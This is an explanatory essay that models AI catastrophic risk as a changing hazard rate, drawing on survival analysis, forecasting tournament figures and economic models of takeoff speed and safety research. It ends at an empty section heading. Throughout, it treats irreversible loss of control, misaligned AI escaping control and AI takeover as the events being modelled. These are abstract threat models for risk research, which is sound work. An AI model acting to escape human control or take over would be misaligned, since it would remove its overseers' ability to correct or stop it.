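# Modelling AI Catastrophic Risk as a Changing Hazard Rate

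## Hazard rates and what a constant rate assumes

Public estimates of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence usually give one probability and one date, such as the chance of disaster within ten years or by the end of the century. They don't show whether the risk is spread evenly across the period or falls almost entirely in the last few years. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, describes this timing with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Nineteenth-century marine and life insurers used this method to set their prices, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and engineers now apply the same mathematics to fuel pumps and memory chips.

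The main dispute about AI's hazard rate is whether it is constant. Many estimates rely on a constant rate, though this assumption is often unstated. Other modellers think the rate rises as AI systems become more capable, rises and later falls, or jumps with each new system. A rate that changes over time, gradually or suddenly, is called a nonstationary hazard.

### Which event the rate describes

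A hazard rate is the rate of a particular event, and writers on AI risk use different events. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. It treats existential risk, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as a subset. Gan (2026) uses an irreversible loss of human control over AI as the event in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how fast AI companies should advance. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the wider field, notes that global catastrophic risk has no single crisp definition.

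The choice changes the estimates a great deal. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast existential and catastrophic risks. In a post written with the institute, Hadshar gives the median forecasts for two AI events: a catastrophe, in which more than 10 percent of humans die within five years, and extinction, in which fewer than 5,000 people remain. The AI experts' median forecasts were 12 percent for catastrophe by 2100 and 3 percent for extinction by 2100. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave medians of 0.01 percent for catastrophe by 2030 and 0.0001 percent for extinction by 2030.

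Here catastrophe means Gan's event, an irreversible loss of control in which people permanently lose the ability to stop or correct what AI systems do. Forecasts of extinction or mass death concern other events, so their rates are not interchangeable with this one. An irreversible event is also technically preferable because, strictly, a hazard rate describes a first failure that nobody repairs. NIST calls it incorrect to use the term for systems that fail, return to service and fail again, which need a different quantity, the rate of occurrence of failures. Humanity can lose control irreversibly only once. If a modeller instead chose a disaster that killed five million people, which could happen more than once, they would have to say whether the rate covers the first such disaster or all of them.

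The definition must also specify a time period. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects defining existential catastrophe simply as human extinction, in part because extinction is inevitable at some point. An event that is bound to happen eventually has a probability of 1 if no time limit is set, so only its timing is informative.

### Hazard, survival and cumulative hazard

The survival probability S(t) is the chance that the catastrophe has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The hazard rate h(t) is f(t) / S(t), where f(t) is the probability density of the catastrophe at time t, as assessed at time 0. Dividing by S(t) makes the rate conditional on the catastrophe not having happened yet. NIST compares the hazard rate to a speedometer reading, which applies to one instant and may change in the next.

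Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H(t), and one formula connects it to survival:

S(t) = exp(-H(t))

The probability of a catastrophe by time t is 1 - exp(-H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard rate added up over the period. The exponential comes from dividing the period into slices so short that the rate barely changes within any of them. The chance of getting through one slice without a catastrophe is 1 minus the rate times the slice's length. The chance of getting through all of them is the product of these chances, which tends to exp(-H(t)) as the slices shrink.

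In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, but the probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11 percent, because the hazard in later months applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. The gap becomes large at higher levels. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386. Cumulative hazard can exceed 1 because it is not a probability.

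The hazard rate at every moment determines the whole distribution of event times, as IEEE's *Hazard Function* points out. The probability that the event happens by a given date fixes only the cumulative hazard H at that date, and infinitely many hazard curves are consistent with that value.

### From a date to a yearly rate

The constant annual rate equivalent to a probability p over several years is the cumulative hazard, H = -ln(1 - p), divided by the number of years. A 20 percent risk over 20 years gives a cumulative hazard of 0.223 and a rate of 0.0112, or 1.1 percent a year. Dividing 20 percent by 20 directly gives 1 percent a year, which compounds to only about 18 percent over the 20 years. *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, a NASA note by Adams on confusing probabilities with rates, converts a rate to a probability for a "100-year" flood. At a constant rate of one per century,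 such a flood has a 9.5 percent chance of happening at least once in any ten years.

The conversion gives an average rate, and using it for every year assumes that the rate is constant. In the example, this assumption makes a large difference to the starting rate. If the rate instead doubles every two years, then h(t) = h(0) × 2^(t/2). Over 20 years it doubles ten times, and the cumulative hazard is h(0) × (2 / ln 2) × (2^10 - 1), or about 2,952 times the starting rate. For the total to remain 0.223, the starting rate must be 0.0000756 a year.

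| | Constant rate | Rate doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at the start | 1.1% a year | 0.008% a year |
| Rate after 10 years | 1.1% a year | 0.24% a year |
| Rate after 20 years | 1.1% a year | 7.7% a year |
| Risk in the first decade | 10.6% | 0.7% |
| Risk in the second decade, if the first passes safely | 10.6% | 19.5% |
| Risk over all 20 years | 20% | 20% |

The rate that doubles every two years stays below the constant rate until the fifteenth year, and half of its cumulative hazard falls in the last two years. The two-year doubling time is arbitrary, but a forecaster who says only "20 percent in 20 years" has not specified which of these columns they mean.

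Real statements are often harder to convert. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. That is an average of at least 1.05 percent a year. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the same statement but then paraphrases it as a risk "by 2030". That leaves a little over four years and implies about 2.5 percent a year, more than double the original rate. Shendruk's complaint is that no data support such figures, and converting them to annual rates does not address this, because the result is still an opinion.

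Some statements can't be converted into a hazard rate because they lack a date or a probability. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, spoke of at least a 10 percent chance of extinction, but The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gives no date for it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. His warning includes no number and concerns a different event from Hubinger's.

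Forecasts for several dates are more useful because they imply an average rate for each period between those dates. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave median probabilities of AI catastrophe of 0.35 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 12 percent by 2100. These imply average rates of roughly 0.04 percent a year up to 2030, 0.24 percent from then until 2050, and 0.15 percent for the rest of the century. Holding the first rate constant would give a probability of about 3 percent by 2100 instead of 12. The superforecasters' medians for catastrophe also imply a rate that rises steeply and then falls somewhat. But their medians for extinction imply a rate that is still rising after 2050, from about 0.0015 to 0.007 percent a year, so the shape of the curve depends on the event.

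I would not lean hard on these shapes.

The median at each date may come from a different forecaster, and all the forecasters made their predictions in 2022, before most of the AI systems now in use existed. Still, none of the four sets of medians fits a constant rate.

### No memory

With a constant rate λ, the cumulative hazard is λt and the probability of survival is exp(-λt). NIST's *Exponential* notes that no other distribution has a constant failure rate, so assuming a constant rate means assuming an exponential distribution. This distribution is memoryless, which means the chance of getting through the next ten years is the same at the start as it is after fifty safe years. In the example, the expected wait for a catastrophe is 1 / 0.0112, or about 90 years, and after fifty years without one, the expected further wait is still about 90 years.

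This has an odd consequence for people who give rolling forecasts. Someone who says "10 percent within the next decade" every year, and never changes the number, is in effect describing a constant rate. With the doubling rate, a 20 percent risk over the first 20 years would give way to another 20 percent in the two years after that. (The lack of memory belongs to the process. A person unsure of the rate can still learn something from quiet years.)

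Some processes do have a constant hazard rate. NIST's examples are the clicks of a Geiger counter and the arrival of cosmic-ray particles. Sandberg (2017) applies this model to humanity in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*. Disasters arrive at rate λ, each has a probability p of being large enough to kill everyone, and the probability of surviving to time t is exp(-pλt), whatever the distribution of smaller disasters. A constant rate seems reasonable for asteroids and supernovas, since an asteroid doesn't change while humanity waits for it. For AI, a constant rate requires that the systems of ten years from now be no more dangerous per year of operation than today's, or that better safeguards offset each gain in capability almost exactly. Either assumption could be true, but it would need justification.

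Sandberg's survival curves make it easy to see when a hazard isn't constant. On a logarithmic vertical axis, survival under a constant hazard is a straight line whose slope gives the rate. A lasting rise in the hazard makes the line steeper from that point on, while a single dangerous transition makes it drop vertically. This difference between danger that builds up over time and danger that comes with each advance matters later for the choice of model. The curve for individual humans stays high and then falls steeply, because the hazard of death grows exponentially with age. Species survival looks closer to the constant-hazard case, though for one group of fossil plankton the risk of extinction seems to have roughly doubled between 1 and 40 million years of age. Sandberg expects new dangerous technologies to bend humanity's curve downward too.

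The hazard can also fall, and if it falls fast enough, the cumulative hazard stays below a finite limit. If the rate in the example starts at 1.1 percent a year and halves every two years, the probability that the catastrophe ever happens is about 3 percent, whereas at a constant 1.1 percent the catastrophe is certain in the long run. Sandberg treated the exercise as qualitative and doubted that anyone knew enough to draw up a sensible mortality table for the species.

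### What the average is good for

Any smooth rate is nearly constant over a short enough period. NIST recommends approximating a changing rate with a series of constant rates, each the average for its own week or month. The faster the rate changes, the shorter these periods need to be. In the doubling example, the rate grows by about 3 percent over a month, which hardly matters, and by 41 percent over a year, which may matter.

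The average is also exact for anyone who needs only the total risk over the full period, say to compare it with the total from nuclear war. But it can mislead when timing matters. Suppose a measure halves the hazard for ten years and then lapses. Under the constant rate, it cuts the 20-year risk from 20 percent to 15.4 percent, whichever decade it covers. Under the doubling rate, the same measure cuts the risk only to 19.7 percent if it covers the first decade, but to 10.9 percent if it covers the second. Sandberg advises reducing ongoing risks as early as possible, which is right under either curve for a permanent reduction but can be badly wrong for a temporary one.

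Over longer horizons, the assumed shape of the hazard rate can affect the result more than anything else. Sepulveda-Jimenez compared three hazard structures for an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation within 1,000 years and got median probabilities from about 0.01 to 0.49. The lowest comes from a case labelled "post-alignment", so part of the spread reflects a different scenario. Even so, the range was wider than the uncertainty within any one model, and Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single long-run figure is best read as a statement of the modeller's assumptions.

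Replacing the constant rate with a changing one requires three more terms. A covariate is a measured quantity, such as capability, that can raise or lower the hazard rate in a model. Methods such as Cox regression estimate its effect from data. Exposure is the amount of use in which an event could have happened, such as miles driven or hours of work by AI agents. Dividing the number of events by exposure gives a rate. Because no AI catastrophe has happened yet, the data have to come from precursors, which are lesser events, such as contained failures and near misses, that could have led to a catastrophe under worse conditions.

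## Choosing whether the rate follows time, capability or each advance

A modeller who drops the assumption of a constant hazard rate has to decide what the rate depends on. It could depend on calendar time, the capability of AI systems, or each advance to a more capable system. Each choice can match the same forecast of total risk, but they lead to different advice about how fast to advance. If risk accumulates with every month spent at a dangerous level of capability, moving through that level quickly lowers the total, but if the risk comes from the advance itself, the pace may not matter.

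Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies the distinction to the timing of AI. A state risk, such as that of an asteroid strike, comes from being in a vulnerable condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk is a spike that accompanies a single dangerous event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. In a hazard model, a state risk is a rate that applies throughout the time spent at a level of capability, while a step risk is a fixed amount of cumulative hazard that each advance adds, however long the advance takes.

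AI probably carries both. A company might lose control of a new model during training or in its first days of use, but a model that then runs for a year also has a year in which to fail. If reaching level i adds a step hazard s_i, and the level then lasts d_i months at a rate of r_i a month, the total is

H = Σ s_i + Σ (r_i × d_i)

A change of pace alters only the second sum.

### The shapes and who holds them

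Modellers often start with a constant rate. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, begins with a "Simple Model", taken from Toby Ord, in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction in every century. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) spreads each forecaster's extinction risk for 2023 to 2100 evenly over the years. For AI, the best argument for a constant rate is that someone with no idea whether capability or safeguards will improve faster has no particular reason to expect the rate to rise or fall.

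The rate may rise because more capable systems can do more damage when they fail, and because more people come to run them. The second effect can be large by itself. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models civilisations in which multiple actors could each use a technology that would destroy the civilisation. With a constant number of actors, one choice of values gives a median lifetime of 600 years. If the number of actors grows by 1 percent a year while the risk from each stays the same, the median drops to about 190 years.

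Other modellers tie the rate to the size of the economy. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI that has taken over the economy and whose values became fixed before anyone noticed that growth was dangerous, so it spends nothing on protection. The hazard rate of human extinction might then be proportional to a power of consumption, and in an exponentially growing economy it would grow exponentially too. For their numerical work they prefer two milder forms, one in which the rate follows the logarithm of consumption and so rises linearly over time, and one in which it levels off. Extinction is eventually certain under all of these forms because the rate never falls, but the expected wait can differ enormously. The model starts at an AI takeover that Growiec and Prettner expect to be irreversible. People have already lost control by then, so someone modelling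 that loss can reuse the functional forms but not the numbers.

A rate that rises and then falls fits what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", when a civilisation has technology that could destroy it but has not yet learned to manage that technology. If it survives this period, it is relatively safe afterward. *Time of perils*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports Carl Shulman's view that the rate of existential catastrophe will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, in part because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters. In McAleese's AI-specific version, an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to remove all further risks.

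McAleese treats superintelligence as a step risk, meaning that cumulative risk rises sharply when it arrives and then stays flat, because either the catastrophe has happened or the AI prevents any later one. The economist Charles Jones likewise models risky technology as Russian roulette, with each new development a pull of the trigger.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates decisive risk, which comes from abrupt, large-scale events, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions such as mass manipulation, surveillance and job losses weaken institutions until a triggering event causes their irreversible collapse. The decisive and accumulative types match step and state risk poorly. A state hazard depends on the present level of capability, but under the accumulative hypothesis the rate also depends on history, since the same AI system is more dangerous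 in a society weakened by ten years of disruption. A model of accumulative risk therefore needs a second covariate for accumulated damage, and perhaps a rate of repair, since Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries.

Decisive risks can also arrive late. In one of Growiec and Prettner's cases, an AI places no value on something people need to live, such as oxygen or fresh water, but cannot yet produce what it wants without that resource. People survive until the AI discovers how to do so, and then they all die. The hazard is tied to an advance that may come long after the takeover.

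### Adding hazard over levels instead of dates

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, compare different speeds of progress with a change of variables. Suppose the hazard rate h depends only on the level of technology, A, and that technology at level A advances at speed v(A). Crossing a thin band of levels of width dA takes a time of dA / v(A). The cumulative hazard from that band is the rate multiplied by the time spent in it, or h(A) × dA / v(A). Adding up the bands gives

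H = ∫ h(A(t)) dt = ∫ [h(A) / v(A)] dA

The two integrals are equal as long as technology keeps advancing, so that it crosses each level exactly once. In the second, speed appears only in the denominator, so doubling the speed at every level halves the cumulative hazard, even though the dangerous levels arrive sooner and the hazard rate climbs faster over time.

Suppose AI passes through three levels of capability, with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 percent a month, and spends 12 months at each. The levels add 0.012, 0.06 and 0.24 to the cumulative hazard, for a total of 0.312 and a 27 percent chance of catastrophe. If progress is twice as fast, each level lasts six months, the total falls to 0.156, and the chance falls to 14 percent. Most of this reduction comes from the third level. Doubling the speed only there would lower the chance to 17 percent, while doubling it only at the first level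 would lower it to 26 percent.

Now suppose the same amounts of hazard attach to the three advances themselves. The total is 0.312 whether the advances take three years or three months, and the risk stays at 27 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover both cases by letting the rate depend on speed as well as level:

h = c × A^α × v^ζ, which gives H = ∫ c × A^α × v^(ζ - 1) dA

Here c and α set how dangerous each level is, and ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the rate responds to speed. With ζ = 0, the model has only a state hazard. With ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the rate but halves how long it applies, so the two effects cancel. A ζ above 1 means that advances made close together are more dangerous than the same advances made in sequence, perhaps because the people checking them can't keep up.

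| Value of ζ | Effect of double speed on the rate | Cumulative hazard at double speed | Risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (state hazard) | None | 0.156 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times higher | 0.221 | 20% |
| 1 (step hazard) | 2 times higher | 0.312 | 27% |
| 2 | 4 times higher | 0.624 | 46% |

At the original speed every row gives 27 percent, so a forecast of the total can't reveal ζ.

Under a pure state hazard, halting at the first level leaves the rate at 0.1 percent a month indefinitely. After 26 years, this adds up to as much hazard as passing through all three levels. Under a step hazard, halting removes all later risk, while going at half speed removes none of it.

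### When faster progress raises the risk

The example assumed no risk after the third level. If the rate instead stays at 2 percent a month from then on, the original schedule still gives a 27 percent risk over 36 months. The faster schedule completes the third level after 18 months and spends the other 18 at 2 percent a month, which raises the risk to 40 percent. Over a long enough period, both schedules end in catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this, and for that case they show only that a temporary acceleration can't lower a chance of long-run survival that is already zero. The acceleration can still bring the catastrophe forward, which matters to anyone alive now.

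In intermediate cases the hazard rate falls, but too slowly for long-run survival to be possible. If the rate is 1/A, for example, the cumulative hazard grows without limit when A rises by one unit a year, but stays finite when A grows exponentially. A permanent acceleration in A's growth can therefore make survival possible where it was impossible before.

A more practical difficulty is that some protection improves with time, whatever happens to technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample, in which the rate is A × x and x = (1 + t)^-2 represents such safeguards. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

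In the three-level example, the safer schedule depends on how quickly safety research lowers the rates. If research halves the rate at every level at the end of each calendar year, the original schedule carries a 9.7 percent risk and the double-speed schedule 9.2 percent, so the advantage of speed almost disappears. If research instead cuts each rate to a quarter of its previous value every year, the risks are 4.1 and 6.4 percent, and the original schedule is safer.

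A modeller needs to know where protection comes from. Laws, inspectorates and research by human scientists mostly develop over calendar time. But Growiec and Prettner describe the AI industry's main plan as using each generation of AI systems that do research to help align the next, and insofar as this works, protection follows capability. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result also applies only to a balanced acceleration, which brings every influence on the hazard forward together. Speeding up AI capabilities while alignment research continues at its old pace leads to a different path, which may be worse.

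McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. Delaying superintelligence by a year is then worthwhile if humanity's other risks come to less than about one point in that year. Natural risks are far below that, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Ord estimates this century's existential risk at one in six overall and one in ten from AI, which leaves six or seven points for everything else, or less than 0.1 a year. On these figures, delay is worthwhile even if alignment research is only a tenth as productive as McAleese supposed.

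But the comparison assumes that AI is harmless until superintelligence arrives. If the delay meant an extra year at the third level in the example, it would add 0.24 to the cumulative hazard, and one point of progress would offset only a small part of that. An extra year at the first level would add only 0.012, which a year of research might well offset, so the timing of a pause can matter as much as its length.

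### Whether the danger will fall

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model contains no reason to expect the rate to come down. They add one from economics, which is that richer societies buy more safety. In the extended model, technology at level A allows consumption of up to A, and a planner chooses the fraction x of this that people actually consume. Giving up the rest makes society safer:

h = c × A^α × x^β, with β greater than α

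Technology raises the hazard directly at every stage. But because β exceeds α, a society that held its consumption fixed and devoted all further growth to safety would lower its hazard. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal and the future is worth comparatively little, so the planner sets x to 1 and the hazard rises. Once they are rich, a little more consumption hardly matters and they have much more to lose. The planner then starts to restrict dangerous activity, and the hazard peaks and declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve economists have proposed for pollution.

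In the model, long-run survival depends on γ, a parameter for how quickly the value of extra consumption declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely is positive if γ is above 1, but catastrophe is certain if γ is 1 or below, even under the planner's best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with common estimates in macroeconomics.

Their simulation begins in about 1949 and gives a present hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a peak about 25 years from now, and a 65 percent chance of surviving from today onward. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. Under the long-run formula with their values, the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year, so halving it takes more than 170 years. This decline is too slow to match the view that the dangerous period for AI will last a few years.

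Policy can also change the result for step hazard. Once the planner is sacrificing some consumption, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β / (γ - 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. Without policy, the threshold was 1. This result depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that it doesn't apply to equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

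Thorstad doubts that risk will fall. If new technology is why risk is high today, more powerful technology is, on the face of it, a reason to expect more risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or how much it would help. Greater unity between countries, for example, would make each decision-maker care about more of the people at risk. But several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's population, so he estimates that unity could make them value safety at most twenty times as much. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these account for very little of the risk that worries people like Ord.

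Thorstad also makes several objections to the economic argument, aimed at a 2020 version that Aschenbrenner wrote alone. That version made consumption the source of danger, whereas the people most worried about AI and engineered diseases blame technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands this criticism, and they seem to be right, because in it technology raises the hazard directly. Thorstad's other objections still apply. Safety technology can itself be dangerous, since someone could use a system for deflecting asteroids to direct one at Earth. Safety is also a global public good, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that faster growth may raise total risk if policy is bad enough, which could apply to AI because companies racing to build it don't much resemble a planner.

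The size of the fall in risk matters as well as its direction. Thorstad supposes a risk of 20 percent a century for two centuries, then a lower risk, and asks how much it would be worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth. The cut is worth as much as 160 centuries of human life if the later risk is 0.01 percent a century, but only 1.6 centuries if it is 1 percent. The length of the dangerous period matters too, since humanity would have only an 11 percent chance of surviving ten centuries at 20 percent.

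In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every other risk. This is the most important version of the claim for a model of AI hazard, so his scepticism about the other versions doesn't settle whether the time of perils will end. However, if the event being modelled is an irreversible loss of control, an AI that kept everyone safe but that nobody could correct or switch off would bring the rate to zero only because the event had already happened.

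### Reading a curve off dated forecasts

Forecasts for several dates give some evidence about shape. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at p1 by year t1 and p2 by the later year t2. The average hazard rate between those years is

ln[(1 - p1) / (1 - p2)] / (t2 - t1)

The logarithm contains the ratio of the chances of surviving to each date, so the result is conditional on reaching t1 safely. Repeating the calculation for each pair of neighbouring dates gives a rate that is constant within each interval but can change from one interval to the next.

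The AI experts' medians in the 2022 tournament imply a hazard rate of ln(0.9965 / 0.95) / 20, or 0.24 percent a year, from 2030 to 2050, and 0.15 percent a year in the next period. This looks like a time of perils that peaks before mid-century, but the peak would nearly disappear if the median for 2050 were 4 percent instead of 5. The two rates would then be 0.19 and 0.17 percent. People often round such answers to the nearest whole number, so rounding could explain most of the fall after 2050.

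Averaging a group's forecasts can also produce a falling rate that no member expects. Suppose half the forecasters believe in a constant rate of 1 percent a year and the other half in 0.01 percent. Averaging their survival curves gives a rate that starts at about 0.5 percent and drops to about 0.28 percent after a century, because the high-rate curves shrink faster and so contribute less to the average. It is better to work out each person's staircase first and then compare them.

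A forecast for a single date doesn't show how the hazard rate changes before then. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 an average probability of 5 percent, of which AI accounted for about 3 points. Treating those points as a 3 percent risk from AI alone and spreading it evenly to 2100 gives a rate of 0.04 percent a year. But the site's median date for AI that can do all economically valuable work was 2032. If all of the AI risk fell in the five years after that, the same 2100 forecast would imply a rate of 0.6 percent a year in those years, about fifteen times higher.

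Even a well-chosen stepped hazard rate is a function of calendar time, so it mixes a forecaster's beliefs about when AI will reach each capability level with beliefs about how dangerous each level is. A change in either set of beliefs can shift the rate. To separate them, a modeller has to ask conditional questions, such as the probability of losing control within a year of AI reaching a specified level, and then ask separately when AI will reach that level.

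Forecasters may also expect something else to end the period of danger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses pandemic forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 to estimate the extra yearly mortality risk during a time of perils. To allow for such an ending, its model includes a constant yearly chance of leaving the present era, most likely through a collapse of civilisation from other causes or an economic transformation by AI. Without that chance, the estimate would be too low, because the model would spread the forecast risk over more years than the forecasters had in mind.

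### Whether any rate is defensible

Some researchers reject attempts to put a probability on AI existential risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe such figures as speculation that "pseudo-quantification" has made respectable. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but finds so little data behind them that he recommends ways of handling uncertainty that don't require probabilities. Other extinction risks are also hard to estimate. *Extinction of the human species* attributes the deep uncertainty in this field to the fact that extinction would require events that are either very rare in the historical record or entirely new. Numerical claims are common despite the shortage of evidence, and Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024),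 in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 of them about 13 kinds of existential hazard.

The forecasting tournament gives the sceptics some support. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing their reasons, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. Their disagreement was especially wide on long-run threats from AI. If they had been weighing shared evidence, their views should have converged.

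Sepulveda-Jimenez shows that the shape of the curve is as hard to estimate as its level. He compared three model structures, and the median probability of an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years ranged from about 0.01 to 0.49. One structure was a time of perils, another was a Markov chain in which civilisation moves at random between conditions that carry different risks, and in the third the hazard depended on how capability and governance develop. He fitted the models to the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100, which provide little information about the following nine centuries. The data also barely changed his initial assumptions about a parameter linking extinction, as the forecasters understood it, to collapse in his models.

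Simple arithmetic gives a similar spread. Suppose everyone agrees on a 1 percent risk in the first century. If the hazard then disappears, the risk over 1,000 years is also 1 percent. If it stays constant, the risk is just under 10 percent, and if it doubles every century, catastrophe is almost certain.

This is a strong argument against quoting a single long-run figure, but a weaker one against modelling, because people who refuse to give a number still have opinions about speed. Anyone who says a pause would make AI safer is assuming that protection grows with time, or that the pause will prevent some dangerous advances altogether. People who think a pause is pointless or harmful also make assumptions about these things, and to build a model, both groups would at least have to write their assumptions down.

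## A worked model of a rate that rises with capability

Gan's model of a frontier AI company makes a full set of such assumptions and gives each a number. It covers the takeoff period, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan attributes loss of control to misalignment. More capable systems are more likely to pursue goals their developers did not intend and better able to escape control. A few equations determine the hazard rate, so a reader can trace it month by month and see which assumption produces which result.

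### From compute to a hazard rate

The company's compute, meaning its chips, data centres and electricity, doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses 45 percent of it for serving customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research.

Capability, F, is an index that runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. It advances at this pace:

pace of F = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

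Here K is total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive that research is when models of capability F help with it. Because of the square root, the company needs four times the compute to double the pace. Over 18 months, compute grows eightfold, which multiplies the pace by 2.8. Research productivity grows tenfold because better models speed up work on their successors, and together these make the pace 28 times what it was at the start. Capability therefore takes 15.1 months to reach 0.5 and about three more to reach 1. At 0.5, research runs 3.2 times as fast as at the start for the same compute.

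Safety knowledge, S, starts at zero and grows with safety research. Gan measures it by its effect on the hazard: adding 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard rate at every later level. When safety gets its usual 5 percent of compute, a month of work adds 0.086 to S, which cuts later hazard by 8.3 percent. Half of this learning comes from studying the company's deployed models and needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so moving all compute into safety makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

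The hazard rate per month combines these quantities:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of F] × exp(-S)

Here h(F) is the monthly state hazard at capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by the pace gives a monthly rate. Knowledge reduces both terms by the same proportion.

At the start, the state and step hazards are each 0.00235 a month and there is no safety knowledge, so the total rate is 0.0047 a month. By the end, each hazard has risen to 2.82 a month, which would make the total 5.64 without safety knowledge. But 18 months of research have raised safety knowledge, S, to 1.55, which multiplies the total by exp(-1.55), or about 0.21, and lowers it to 1.20 a month. That rate, held for one month, would mean about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

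### Where the numbers come from

Five of the inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating AI development that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. In its worked example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to around 40 percent. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and it offers the figures only as an example.

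| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Example |
| Risk at full speed | 75% | Example |
| Risk under a cap | 40% | Example |
| Time a halted leader has before a rival catches up | 12 months | Example |
| Frontier companies | 3 | Example |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
| Rise in research productivity | Tenfold | Assumed |
| Shares for customers, capability and safety | 45%, 50%, 5% | Assumed |
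| Hazard in the upper half of the capability range | Three quarters | Assumed |
| Share of full-speed hazard that is state hazard | Half | Assumed |
| Initial pace of capability | 0.0123 a month | Fitted to the 18 months |
| Initial hazard per unit of capability | 0.381 | Fitted to the 75% |
| Knowledge from a month of usual safety research | 0.086 | Fitted to the 40% |

A few of the assumptions have some support in company data. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, and treats this as a fast case. Based on the company's accounts, paying customers made up at most 27 to 38 percent of compute spending, somewhat below the assumed 45.

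The model reproduces three judgments exactly, but it has three adjustable constants, so the good fit is no evidence for the model. A constant hazard rate could match the 75 percent just as well. The shape of the full-speed curve is also an assumption. Gan first decided how the hazard should be spread over capability levels, then chose h(F) and k(F) to produce that spread after allowing for the knowledge gained along the way.

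To fit the productivity of safety research, Gan treated the 40 percent risk as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. The companion paper on compute describes this as a modelling choice that makes safety research productive. The choice fits awkwardly with the original proposal, which favours spending extra time late in takeoff, and the productivity estimate depends heavily on it. If the same pause cut the risk only to 60 percent, a month of research would remove about 3.6 percent of later hazard instead of 8.3 percent.

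### The same total at a constant rate

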